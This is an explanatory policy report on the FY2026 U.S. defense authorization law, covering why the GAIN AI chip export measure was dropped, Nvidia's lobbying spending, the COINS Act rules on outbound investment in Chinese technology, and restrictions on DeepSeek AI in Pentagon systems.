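Four armed services leaders negotiated the final text. Wicker and Reed represented the Senate, and Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, and Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat, represented the House. Wicker and Reed had put the chip measure in their package. Unless they changed their minds, they either traded it for something else or met resistance from the House, the party leaders or another committee.

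The party leaders control whether and when a final bill reaches the floor, so they can insist on changes to it. Lobbyists on both sides appealed to them. The Semiconductor Industry Association sent its September letter opposing the act to Speaker Mike Johnson, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, Thune and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. Four days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass asked Thune and Schumer to keep the act. Schumer began supporting the revised bill in October.

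Export controls fall under two other committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. Senate Banking holds oversight hearings on them, such as *Protecting America's AI Advantage*. By custom, the armed services leaders consult the responsible committees before accepting a provision from outside their own field. An objection from a committee's chair, public or private, can be enough to keep the provision out.

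In 2025, Brian Mast chaired House Foreign Affairs and Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, chaired Senate Banking. Mast, Scott, Wicker and Rogers do not appear to have said publicly why the final bill omitted the measure. Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, was one of the measure's two original sponsors, so any objection from that committee's leadership would have had to come from Republicans.

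### The second request and Huang's visit

By November 20, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the measure, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Sacks had focused on Senate Republicans in September, when the Senate was considering the text. By November, the House also had to agree, which gave the administration a second chamber where it could stop the measure.

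After the Senate vote, Banks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that he saw "growing support" for the bill but was concerned that Nvidia was spending "literally millions of dollars" lobbying against it.

In the first week of December, two people familiar with the negotiations told Nextgov/FCW that they did not expect the measure in the final bill. One of them said, "Maybe GAIN is dead," but was "pretty optimistic and confident" about the FIGHT China Act, a proposal to limit American investment in Chinese technology.

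A stronger report followed at 12:50 p.m. Washington time on December 3, when Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the measure out. The full article, which Transport Topics reprinted as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, attributed this to one person familiar with the bill, who cautioned that the situation could still change.

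Huang was in Washington that same day and met with Trump, then privately with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Outside Johnson's office, he told reporters he had come to "answer questions about AI."

Huang's fullest public remarks appear in an Associated Press report by Brown (2025), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. Huang said he supported export controls and that American companies should have "the best and the most and first." That is close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act, although Nvidia opposed making it a condition for export licenses. Huang also said the controls had not slowed China's progress and that Chinese customers would no longer accept degraded chips, so the United States should offer them the most competitive chips it could.

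This request went beyond defeating one bill. The H20 was already a degraded chip, and the administration was then considering allowing exports of the much more powerful H200, which it approved later in December. Trump had also suggested that he might allow a reduced Blackwell chip, despite opposition from some Cabinet members.

Huang told reporters that he and Trump had discussed export controls on Nvidia's chips. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* reported that Huang used their meeting to argue against the GAIN AI Act.

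Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, called the meeting with Huang "a very healthy discussion" and said Nvidia understood that national security required export controls. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the committee, skipped it because he did not consider Huang an objective source on sales to China. Warren complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret and said he should testify at a public hearing.

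The meetings probably did not decide the matter. By early that afternoon, someone familiar with the bill had told Bloomberg that the measure was out, and Nextgov/FCW's sources that week also did not expect it to survive. If the earlier reports about Sacks and other White House officials were right, Trump did not need persuading to oppose it. Huang may have had more to gain that day on the H200 than on the measure.

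### The block on state AI laws

The White House also wanted to add a provision to the defense bill that would stop states from regulating AI. In July, the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from the administration's tax and spending package.

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise revived the idea in November, saying he was considering adding it to the defense bill. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Democrats and more than 280 state lawmakers, including some Republicans, objected. On November 20, the day of the Bloomberg report on the chip measure, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Democratic colleagues that Trump had now endorsed the block and urged them to oppose the entire defense bill (Office of Senator Markey, 2025).

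That threat could have endangered the bill's passage. The House had passed its version in September by only 231–196, and the Senate generally needs 60 votes to end debate, more than Republicans had.

Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision blocking state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025) described "intense pressure from the White House" to include it. Trump then said he would issue an executive order instead.

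Huang had also sided with the administration on state AI laws, warning that they would harm American innovation and national security. Within the same week, the White House and Nvidia succeeded in keeping the chip measure out of the defense bill but failed to get a provision against state AI laws into it. The state-law request was harder because negotiators would have had to add a provision that was in neither chamber's bill, five months after the Senate had rejected a similar proposal almost unanimously, whereas they only had to leave out a chip measure that the House had not passed.

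### The final text, votes and signature

The House Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text on the night of Sunday, December 7, according to MeriTalk, though the Congressional Research Service dates the release to December 8. The text, more than 3,000 pages long, did not include the GAIN AI Act. It did include new limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which Warren welcomed as an "important step."

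Negotiators also left out other proposals, including renewals of a federal technology fund and two cybersecurity programs, so omission from a defense bill does not always indicate strong opposition. The House Armed Services Committee Democrats wrote that the final version had also removed or amended many "partisan riders and poison pills" in the House bill. The chip measure, by contrast, had support from both parties in the Senate.

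The leaders wrote the agreement as a House amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated bill the Senate had already sent to the House. Once the House approved the amendment, the Senate could complete passage by agreeing to it without changes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 7–8 | Armed services leaders release the negotiated text |
| December 10 | The House approves it, 312–112 |
| December 11 | The Senate takes it up |
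| December 17 | The Senate approves it without changes, 77–20 |
| December 18 | Trump signs it as Public Law 119-60 |

An explanatory statement appeared in the Congressional Record on December 10, with the same standing as the report of a formal conference committee. Such statements seldom give the reason a provision was dropped. When only one chamber has passed a provision, negotiators typically describe its contents and record that the agreement does not include it.

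The Senate's vote in December was 77–20, the same as in October, when the bill still contained the chip measure. Individual senators may have switched sides, but removing the measure evidently did not change overall support. In the House, the bill gained 81 votes between September and December. Removing the chip measure cannot explain that gain, because the House's September version did not contain it.

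Trump signed the bill 78 days after the fiscal year began, compared with an average of 45 days since fiscal year 1977. The negotiators were therefore already late when they released the text, and supporters of the chip measure had little time to organize a fight over it.

### How much Nvidia spent

U.S. law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report their lobbying spending every quarter. They list the issues and bills they worked on but give only a single total. Nvidia's filings therefore put an upper limit on what it spent against the GAIN AI Act but don't show the exact amount.

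Nvidia spent $620,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The tracking site Legis1 put the total for the first three quarters at $3.46 million, which leaves about $940,000 for the first. That agrees with Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. The financial data site Quiver Quantitative first listed a fourth-quarter filing of $1.44 million and later listed one of $1.46 million.

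| Quarter | Nvidia's reported lobbying, all issues | Chip policy during the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | about $0.94 million | AI Diffusion Rule issued |
| April–June 2025 | $0.62 million | H20 restricted; Diffusion Rule withdrawn |
| July–September 2025 | $1.9 million | H20 sales approved; GAIN AI Act filed |
| October–December 2025 | $1.46 million | Senate passage and final negotiations |
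| January–March 2026 | $1.29 million | H200 export rule issued |
| April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Senate testimony on chip exports |

The 2026 figures come from NVIDIA (2026), the company's own first-quarter filing, and from *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*. The four quarters of 2025 add up to:

0.94 + 0.62 + 1.90 + 1.46 = $4.92 million

*NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) gives $4.97 million. A later correction to one of the quarterly reports could explain the small difference.

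Banks later put Nvidia's spending at $5 million, which is accurate for all of the company's federal lobbying in 2025 but too high for its campaign against the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia spent about $1.6 million of that in the first half of the year, before Banks had filed the measure. If it spent evenly through the third quarter, it spent about $630,000 in September and roughly $2.1 million from September to December. That money also paid for lobbying on other subjects.

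The subjects Nvidia listed in the fourth quarter included the Chip Security Act, the defense bill, the existing export rules, energy, quantum computing and workforce development. Nvidia did not list the GAIN AI Act by name, but it had no need to, because the defense bill included the chip measure for much of the quarter. The one Senate amendment to the defense bill that Nvidia named, S.A. 3505, is neither the Banks–Warren amendment nor Wicker's package.

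Nvidia also hired an outside lobbying firm, the Vogel Group of Washington, which registered to represent it from August 5, four weeks before Banks filed the measure (*Lobbying Registration*, 2025). A separate filing for $80,000, listed by Quiver Quantitative, covered AI issues in both chambers' defense bills during the third quarter. Adding such amounts to Nvidia's own total would probably count them twice, because companies with their own lobbyists are supposed to include payments to outside firms in the totals they report.

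*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article that draws on Bloomberg's figures, puts Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending at seven times the 2024 level, which implies about $700,000 in 2024. Some of the growth may reflect a decision to lobby with its own staff, since the federal lobbying register lists Nvidia as its own client from March 31, 2025. Spending fell after the measure's defeat but stayed at about twice its level in the second quarter of 2025, so Nvidia did not expand its lobbying only for this fight.

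A year later, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) gave a much larger estimate, describing an effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct it, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. Pritchard could not trace about $3.7 million of the total in the filings, so the estimate is a poor guide to what Nvidia spent on this measure. But Teter's role at the association suggests that its September letter was not entirely independent of Nvidia.

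Even the higher figure is modest for the technology industry. Amazon and Microsoft, which reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, spent $17.9 million and $9.4 million on federal lobbying in 2025, together more than five times Nvidia's reported total. Anthropic, another supporter, spent $1 million in the third quarter and listed the act among its lobbying subjects. The losing side therefore had ample money, but the totals don't measure how hard each company worked on the chip measure, and Amazon and Microsoft had many other interests in Washington.

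Nvidia's access to officials probably mattered more than its budget. Huang could meet the president and a group of senators on the same day, and CBS's sources said Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Nvidia's first-quarter filing for 2026 lists contacts with both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, and three White House policy offices. One of the five lobbyists on that filing had been legislative director for Michael McCaul, a former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

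### Why negotiators probably left it out

White House opposition best explains why the measure was removed, but it was not enough by itself, since it had failed to persuade the Senate in October. The administration had a clear reason to oppose the measure, began early, and in late November was still pressing Congress to drop it. Republicans led both chambers and had little to gain from sending Trump a defense bill that restricted a policy his own officials were pursuing.

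In December, unlike earlier, the House had to agree to a provision it had never passed. Its negotiators had no text of their own to defend, and its leaders could satisfy the White House by rejecting the Senate's. Supporters would have needed enough votes to threaten the bill's passage if the provision was left out. Democrats had made such a threat over state AI laws, but nobody seems to have made one over chips.

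The FIGHT China Act was also missing from the House bill, yet investment limits still became law, so the chip measure's absence from that bill does not by itself explain its removal. One of Nextgov/FCW's sources attributed the act's better prospects to strong support among lawmakers. The act also apparently faced no White House campaign comparable to the one against the chip measure.

The president could have vetoed the bill, but the reports of White House pressure did not describe a threat to do so over chips. The Congressional Research Service lists six fiscal years since 1977 in which a defense authorization became law despite a presidential veto, most recently fiscal 2021. Quietly asking House leaders to remove one provision was far easier than vetoing the whole bill.

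Nvidia's influence is harder to judge, because much of it would have worked through the White House. Sacks argued that controls would help Huawei, as Huang had for years, and Nvidia was in regular contact with the administration. Bloomberg treated the outcome as a victory for the company's lobbying. But the administration had its own stake in the August H20 deal, which gave the government a share of the revenue, and it might have opposed the measure even if Nvidia had not lobbied. The lobbying probably strengthened the administration's position and helped persuade undecided members.

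The evidence that the responsible committees objected is the weakest. The Semiconductor Industry Association had complained that the measure bypassed committee review, and chairs often dislike seeing others legislate in their field. Huang's choice to meet Senate Banking Republicans also suggests that Nvidia considered the committee important. But House Foreign Affairs approved the Remote Access Security Act 51–0 in April 2025 and the Chip Security Act the following March, so it was not generally hostile to new chip controls. Mast or Scott could still have objected privately to this measure, in which case the White House's role may have been smaller than the press reports suggest.

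## The outbound investment law that was enacted

The negotiators who left the chip measure out of the 2026 bill kept limits on outbound investment, meaning investment by U.S. persons in foreign companies or projects. These limits are in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act of 2025, Title LXXXV of the defense law. The Treasury Department already ran an outbound investment program under an executive order. The COINS Act put that program into statute, extended it to more countries and technologies, and gave the president a separate power to sanction Chinese companies.

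### Why governments limit investment as well as exports

Export controls can keep a Chinese company from buying American chips, but they do not stop Americans from financing it. Chinese developers can also raise money at home, so the case for investment limits rests mainly on the help American investors provide along with their money. A venture capital firm often takes a board seat, helps recruit managers, and introduces the company to customers and later investors. Its backing can also attract other investors. Export controls cover little of this help, because introducing a founder to a customer transfers no controlled product or technology.

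The U.S. Treasury's proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), calls these "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. In the Associated Press article *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said capital could speed up the development of military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can."

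Limits on outbound investment depart from traditional U.S. economic policy, according to the Congressional Research Service. Opponents argue that sanctions and export controls can already deal with the risks. Proponents answer that those tools do not address Chinese policies that encourage or require foreign companies to hand technology to Chinese competitors.

The argument for limits is much stronger for stakes in young private companies than for small purchases of listed shares. A fund that owns a tenth of a young private company can influence how it develops, while someone who buys a few Alibaba shares from another shareholder gives the company no advice and no new money. Both Treasury's original rules and the COINS Act largely exempt listed shares.

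### From executive order to statute

Some members of Congress have tried to address American investment in China since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. In July 2023, the Senate voted 91–6 to add a reporting requirement to the defense bill for fiscal 2024, but the final bill left it out.

President Joe Biden acted without Congress on August 9, 2023, by issuing Executive Order 14105. It named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern and covered semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. Treasury proposed detailed rules in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) and published the final version that November. The final rules, which took effect on January 2, 2025, banned some investments and required investors to report others.

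A later president could have revoked the order, which gave supporters in Congress a reason to keep seeking a statute. In December 2024, congressional leaders put investment limits into a government funding bill, but dropped them when support for the bill collapsed. S. 5598, a Senate bill from the same Congress, had nearly the same provision on asking Treasury for advice as the law enacted a year later (U.S. Congress).

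In 2025, Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, led the *Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act*, which the Senate included in its 2026 defense bill. The House version had one title on sanctions and another on banned and reportable investments. The final law, the COINS Act, has the same basic structure, so it is better understood as a revision of the FIGHT China Act than as a rival to it. The House bill's long title referred only to investments in China, but the final law also covers other countries.

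### Whom and what the law covers

The main provisions are in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), which adds a new Title VIII to the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title VII of the 1950 act contains the rules for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The U.S. Code prints the new Title VIII as "subchapter IV," which makes it easy to misidentify the part that Congress amended.

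The law depends on several definitions:

- A **U.S. person** is a citizen or permanent resident, an entity organized under U.S. law (including its foreign branches), or any person in the United States. The rules also extend to foreign entities that a U.S. person controls.
- A **country of concern** is China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, or Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros."
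- A **covered foreign person** is a company that is organized or mainly does business in one of those countries, a member of its political leadership, or an entity that such persons or its government control or own at least 50 percent of.
- A **prohibited transaction** is a covered investment in a technology for which Treasury has banned such investments.
- A **notifiable transaction** is a covered investment that remains legal, but that the investor must report to Treasury within 30 days after completing it.

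The 50 percent figure refers to who owns the foreign company, not to the size of the American investor's stake. A Singapore company that is 60 percent owned by a Beijing company is a covered foreign person, and buying even 1 percent of it could fall under the law. The Singapore company would still be covered if the Beijing company owned only 40 percent but directed or controlled it.

Covered investments include buying equity, making loans that carry equity-like rights, forming joint ventures, and building new operations in a country of concern. The law can also cover Americans who put money into a foreign fund that is likely to make such investments, or who knowingly direct a foreign company's investment. Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) describes these definitions as essentially identical to those in the existing rules.

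The act lists the same five areas of technology for prohibited and notifiable investments:

- semiconductors and microelectronics (for prohibitions, only "advanced" ones);
- AI systems;
- quantum information technologies;
- high-performance computing and supercomputing; and
- hypersonic systems, meaning vehicles and missiles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound.

Congress left Treasury to set the technical limits that separate prohibited from notifiable technologies by regulation. Any technology in these five areas that Treasury does not prohibit is notifiable, unless Treasury also narrows the notifiable category. Treasury can add technologies after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment.

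An investor is liable only for transactions it made knowingly, but the act defines knowledge to include being aware of a high probability that a fact exists or having "reason to know" it. A fund therefore can't avoid liability by declining to ask what its target company does.

### Exceptions

The act exempts many common transactions, although Treasury's regulations can refine most of the exemptions:

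- securities traded on an exchange or over the counter in any country, along with shares in SEC-registered investment funds;
- small stakes as a limited partner, a passive investor in a private fund, or larger ones if the fund gives a binding promise not to use the money for covered investments;
- ordinary banking, including lending, payments and underwriting;
- buying out a covered foreign person's whole interest in a business outside the countries of concern;
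- money that an American parent sends to its own subsidiary for activities that are not covered or that the subsidiary was already doing before the new rules took effect;
- transactions below a minimum value that Treasury sets, or of a type it finds to be in the national interest; and
- transactions completed before December 18, 2025.

The exemption for traded securities is probably the most important. The January 2025 rules contain a similar one, but it does not apply if the buyer gets more than a minority shareholder's standard protections, such as a right to appoint a director. The statute omits that condition, though Treasury can restore it by regulation. Without it, an American fund could buy shares in a listed Chinese company and also gain influence over it.

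### How Treasury enforces the law

The outbound program is sometimes called "reverse CFIUS," as in Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). CFIUS reviews individual deals and can clear them, whereas under the outbound program investors decide for themselves whether a deal is banned, reportable or unrestricted, and Treasury can penalize them if they are wrong.

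The COINS Act adds a process through which an investor can ask Treasury confidentially whether a planned transaction would be a covered one in a prohibited technology. Treasury can publish its guidance with identifying details removed. Treasury's answer is not binding, so a favorable one protects the investor less than a CFIUS clearance would. The Act requires this process only for prohibited technologies, so Treasury need not tell an investor whether a deal is notifiable. Treasury may also restrict requests it considers frivolous.

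Civil penalties match those in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main U.S. sanctions statute. The maximum is the greater of $250,000, which the government adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A fund that made a banned $20 million investment could face a fine of up to:

2 × $20 million = $40 million

Treasury can also make the fund sell its stake. Treasury has the burden of proof, and its regulations must take into account whether the investor reported its own violation. Title VIII provides only for civil penalties. The January 2025 rules, which are based directly on IEEPA, also expose willful violators to criminal prosecution. The act leaves the president's IEEPA powers intact.

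In 2026, Treasury imposed the program's first civil penalty, fining a U.S. company $200,000 for failing to report a subsidiary's $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. The fine was slightly more than twice the value of the investment, so Treasury must have relied on the fixed-dollar maximum. Small investors therefore have reason to take the reporting duty seriously.

Congress authorized $150 million for each of the first two fiscal years after enactment. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) says this suggests Treasury would have significant resources, and compares the amount with CFIUS's fiscal 2025 budget of about $45 million. But Congress must provide the money separately through a spending bill, so the program's actual budget could be much smaller.

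### The power to sanction Chinese companies

A separate part of the act allows the president to bar Americans from investing in, or buying significant amounts of, a foreign company's equity or debt. The company must have a specified tie to China, such as being organized there, and must have knowingly engaged in significant operations in the defense or surveillance technology sector. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, stresses that the act authorizes these sanctions but does not require them.

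The power covers a narrower range of companies than the investment rules. A president cannot use it against a Russian company with no such tie to China, or a Chinese chatbot developer with no significant defense or surveillance business. But it can cover listed shares, which the investment rules exempt, and it does not depend on new Treasury regulations. For example, a president could use it to stop Americans from buying the Hong Kong-listed shares of a Chinese surveillance camera maker.

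Treasury already had a list, based on earlier executive orders, of Chinese military-linked companies whose securities Americans may not buy. The act, as printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Investments*, requires the president to tell Congress by December 18, 2026, whether any company on that list meets the conditions for the new sanctions. It also requires several reports, the first due a year later, on whether companies on five other government lists belong on Treasury's list. The president does not have to sanction the companies identified in these reports.

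Violating these sanctions can bring civil and criminal penalties. The COINS Act, including the sanctions power and Title VIII, expires on December 18, 2032, seven years after enactment.

| | Treasury's rules since January 2, 2025 | COINS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive Order 14105 and IEEPA | Title VIII of the Defense Production Act |
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Maduro |
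| Technologies | Semiconductors, quantum and AI | Also high-performance computing and hypersonic systems; Treasury can add more |
| Line between banned and reportable investments | Technical limits in the rules | Treasury decides by regulation |
| Deadline for reporting | 30 days after completion | Same |
| Minimum value | No general minimum | Treasury sets one |
| Passive stakes in private funds | Exempt up to $2 million, or with a contractual promise | Exempt up to an amount Treasury sets, or with a contractual promise |
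| Advice on a planned deal | General guidance | Confidential, non-binding answers |
| Penalties | Civil and criminal; forced sale | Civil; forced sale |
| Sanctions on Chinese companies | Under separate executive orders | Separate power in the same act |
| Ends | When a president revokes the order | December 18, 2032 |

### Treasury's deadline and its 2026 proposal

The act gives Treasury 450 days, until March 13, 2027, to issue rules on notification. Treasury "may" also issue prohibitions but does not have to. If it issued none, investors would still have to report covered investments in technologies where it could have banned investment.

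The January 2025 rules remain in force until new ones replace them. By October 2026, Treasury had received about 100 notifications under them, or about five a month. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals. The number alone isn't enough to judge the program's success, because the rules could have deterred some investors while others failed to report.

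The new rules Treasury proposed on October 22, 2026 would cover China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* does not list Venezuela among the countries covered. The statute covered Venezuela only under Nicolás Maduro, whom U.S. forces captured in January 2026.

The proposal's largest change for AI is a ban on investing in covered companies that develop any AI system. It calls these systems "super intelligence" or "SI" systems, using Trump's preferred term for AI. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), existing rules ban investments only if the system is for certain uses, such as military ones, or took a very large amount of computation to train, and they require notification for some others.

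*Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, says the new definition would cover anything that runs on an AI model, from software agents to industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. According to the analysis, Treasury dropped its computing thresholds because AI was advancing too quickly for any one number to separate advanced models from ordinary ones.

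The proposal contains several other changes:

- **Biotechnology.** Treasury would use its power to add technologies and ban investments in fields including drug development, biofuels and brain-computer interfaces.
- **Semiconductors.** Investments in companies that make high-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, would be among those banned. Investments in developing or producing any chip that the bans did not cover would be notifiable.
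- **Listed companies.** A notifiable investment would become prohibited if the target or an affiliate appeared on certain government lists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
- **American executives abroad.** A U.S. citizen who knowingly directed a notifiable investment by a foreign company would have to report it personally. Under the existing rules, they only have to stay out of prohibited ones.
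- **Small investments.** The rules would apply only above $50,000.

Treasury would also widen the definition of a covered company to include one whose main business activities are in China, even if its formal headquarters are elsewhere. Rhodium links this change to Manus, an AI startup that moved from China to Singapore. Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American venture firm Benchmark's investment in Manus.

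Wiley calls the changes to the program's scope "modest," while WilmerHale calls the proposal a major expansion. The basic system of bans, notifications and exceptions would stay, which supports Wiley's description. But WilmerHale's is more accurate for investors in AI and biotechnology, because a ban on all AI development and much of biotechnology is a large change for them.

The public can comment until December 7, 2026. Treasury will then issue final rules with an effective date. The proposal is not retroactive, so an investment that is legal under current rules when completed would not become a violation later.

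### Example: buying 8 percent of a Chinese AI developer

Suppose a venture fund organized in Delaware pays $20 million for 8 percent of a private AI developer in Beijing. The fund is a U.S. person, and the developer is a Chinese company. None of the main exceptions applies, because the shares are not publicly traded and the fund is buying them for itself rather than as a passive partner in another fund. The small size of the stake does not exempt the purchase.

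The January 2025 rules prohibit an investment in an AI developer if the company develops AI intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or trains a model with more than 10^25 computational operations. The threshold is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. If none of these conditions applies, the investment is notifiable if training took more than 10^23 operations or if the system is for certain other uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

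A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's internal numbers, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

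If the Beijing developer had trained a similar model for general use, the fund could legally invest as long as it notified Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. The training computation is 33 times the notification threshold but only a third of the prohibition threshold.

The COINS Act lists AI systems among both prohibited and notifiable technologies, and Treasury decides which investments belong in each category. Until the new rules take effect, the fund has to follow the January 2025 thresholds.

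The October 2026 proposal would bar the fund from investing, regardless of the model's size or purpose, because the developer makes an AI system and the price is far above $50,000.

| What the developer has made | January 2025 rules | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A small customer service model, below 10^23 operations | Unrestricted | Prohibited |
| A general-purpose model the size of DeepSeek's V3 | Notifiable | Prohibited |
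| A general-purpose model above 10^25 operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A model of any size designed for military use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The result would probably change if the developer were already listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and the fund bought its publicly traded shares. The exception for public securities would generally apply, unless the president had used the separate sanctions power against the company. If the developer moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept most of its engineers and business in Beijing, the proposal's wider definition would still cover it.

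### Criticisms and replies

Critics who think the program goes too far have a stronger case against Treasury's proposal than against the statute. The proposed ban on AI investments would apply to a small company making warehouse software as well as to a leading developer. Treasury has good reason to replace the old computing threshold, since a model like DeepSeek's V3 fell well below the level for prohibition, but that does not show that every AI investment should be banned. A broad notification requirement would have let Treasury see what Americans were financing without stopping investments that posed little risk.

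In biotechnology, American drug companies could also lose access to Chinese research while European competitors kept theirs. Rhodium says Treasury is concerned about this and expects the administration to press trading partners to adopt similar rules. The act encourages such cooperation but cannot require it. If other governments decline, Chinese companies could replace some American investors with European or Asian ones, although they would lose the American firms' contacts and reputation.

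Investors also worry about the cost of working out which deals are covered. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, asked Treasury for "clear, predictable, and operationally feasible rules," according to FindKnowDo's *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*. Congress said Treasury should choose the least burdensome approach that meets its goals, and allowed it to publish a database of covered companies. The database is optional and would not be complete, so investors would still have to do their own research.

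Others could object that the law leaves too many ways to finance Chinese technology. Americans can buy listed shares, banks can lend, and passive investors can rely on a fund's promise. Notification can also come as late as 30 days after a deal closes, when the company already has the money. Supporters can answer that most of the exempt transactions involve little advice or influence, and that the government can use its sanctions power against the most troubling listed companies. That answer is weakest for large new share offerings, which can give a company a lot of money even if the buyers never speak to its managers.

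A more basic weakness is that the law leaves the executive branch considerable discretion. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* says that revoking the program would now effectively require congressional approval. This is true of the notification requirement, which Treasury must maintain. But a later Treasury secretary could issue new regulations that move a technology from the prohibited category to the notifiable one. The executive branch can also exempt individual activities from a ban if it finds them in the national interest. An administration could use these powers to relax investment limits as part of a trade deal with China.

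As a check on Treasury, Congress required it to notify committees within five business days of granting an exemption and explain why. Treasury must also report every year on enforcement, the notifications it received and any technology it removed from the prohibited list. These requirements let Congress see a change of policy but do not prevent one. The argument for giving Treasury this discretion is that technology changes faster than Congress can amend a statute, as with the aging AI thresholds. In 2026, Treasury used its discretion to propose much stricter rules than the law required.

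### Who supported the law

Outbound investment limits had support from both parties. Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026) describes the defense bill's passage as reflecting a bipartisan consensus on them. The votes on the whole defense bill are weak evidence of that consensus, but the Senate's 91–6 vote in 2023 was specifically about investment. Rhodium credits the House Select Committee on China with driving the COINS Act. Warren also welcomed the limits, despite the loss of the chip measure.

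The White House was considering stricter investment limits months before the Senate passed its defense bill. In February 2025, Trump issued an "America First Investment Policy" that directed Treasury to consider extending the Biden-era restrictions to biotechnology. He later signed the COINS Act as part of the defense law, and Treasury then proposed bans that the act permitted but did not require.

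Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposed regulations would keep adversaries from using American investment to develop technologies that threaten national security, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). Rhodium contrasts the proposal with the administration's generally permissive approach to technology controls and sees it as evidence that competition with China limits how far Trump will go in deals with Beijing.

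## Other China technology measures in the enacted law

Besides the outbound investment limits, Public Law 119-60 contains more than a dozen narrower measures aimed at Chinese technology. Most restrict what federal agencies and their contractors may use or buy. Others limit research funding or expand the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A few deal with exports, mainly of weapons and military technology to allies. When the House approved the text, AP's *Congress would target China with new restrictions in massive defense bill* (2025) contrasted these restrictions with the softer language the administration was using to protect its trade truce with Beijing.

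### Government use: DeepSeek and other Chinese AI

Section 1532, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense until January 17, 2026, 30 days after enactment, to order "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI developed by DeepSeek, its Chinese backer High Flyer, or an entity that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20 percent of. From January 17, contractors could not use such AI to perform Defense Department contracts, though they could still use it in other work.

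Section 1532 treats other Chinese AI more leniently. It told the Secretary only to "consider" guidance against AI that poses a national security risk and comes from a company that is:

- based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- subject to "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence by one of those countries;
- on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies; or
- on the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several U.S. government lists of restricted foreign parties.

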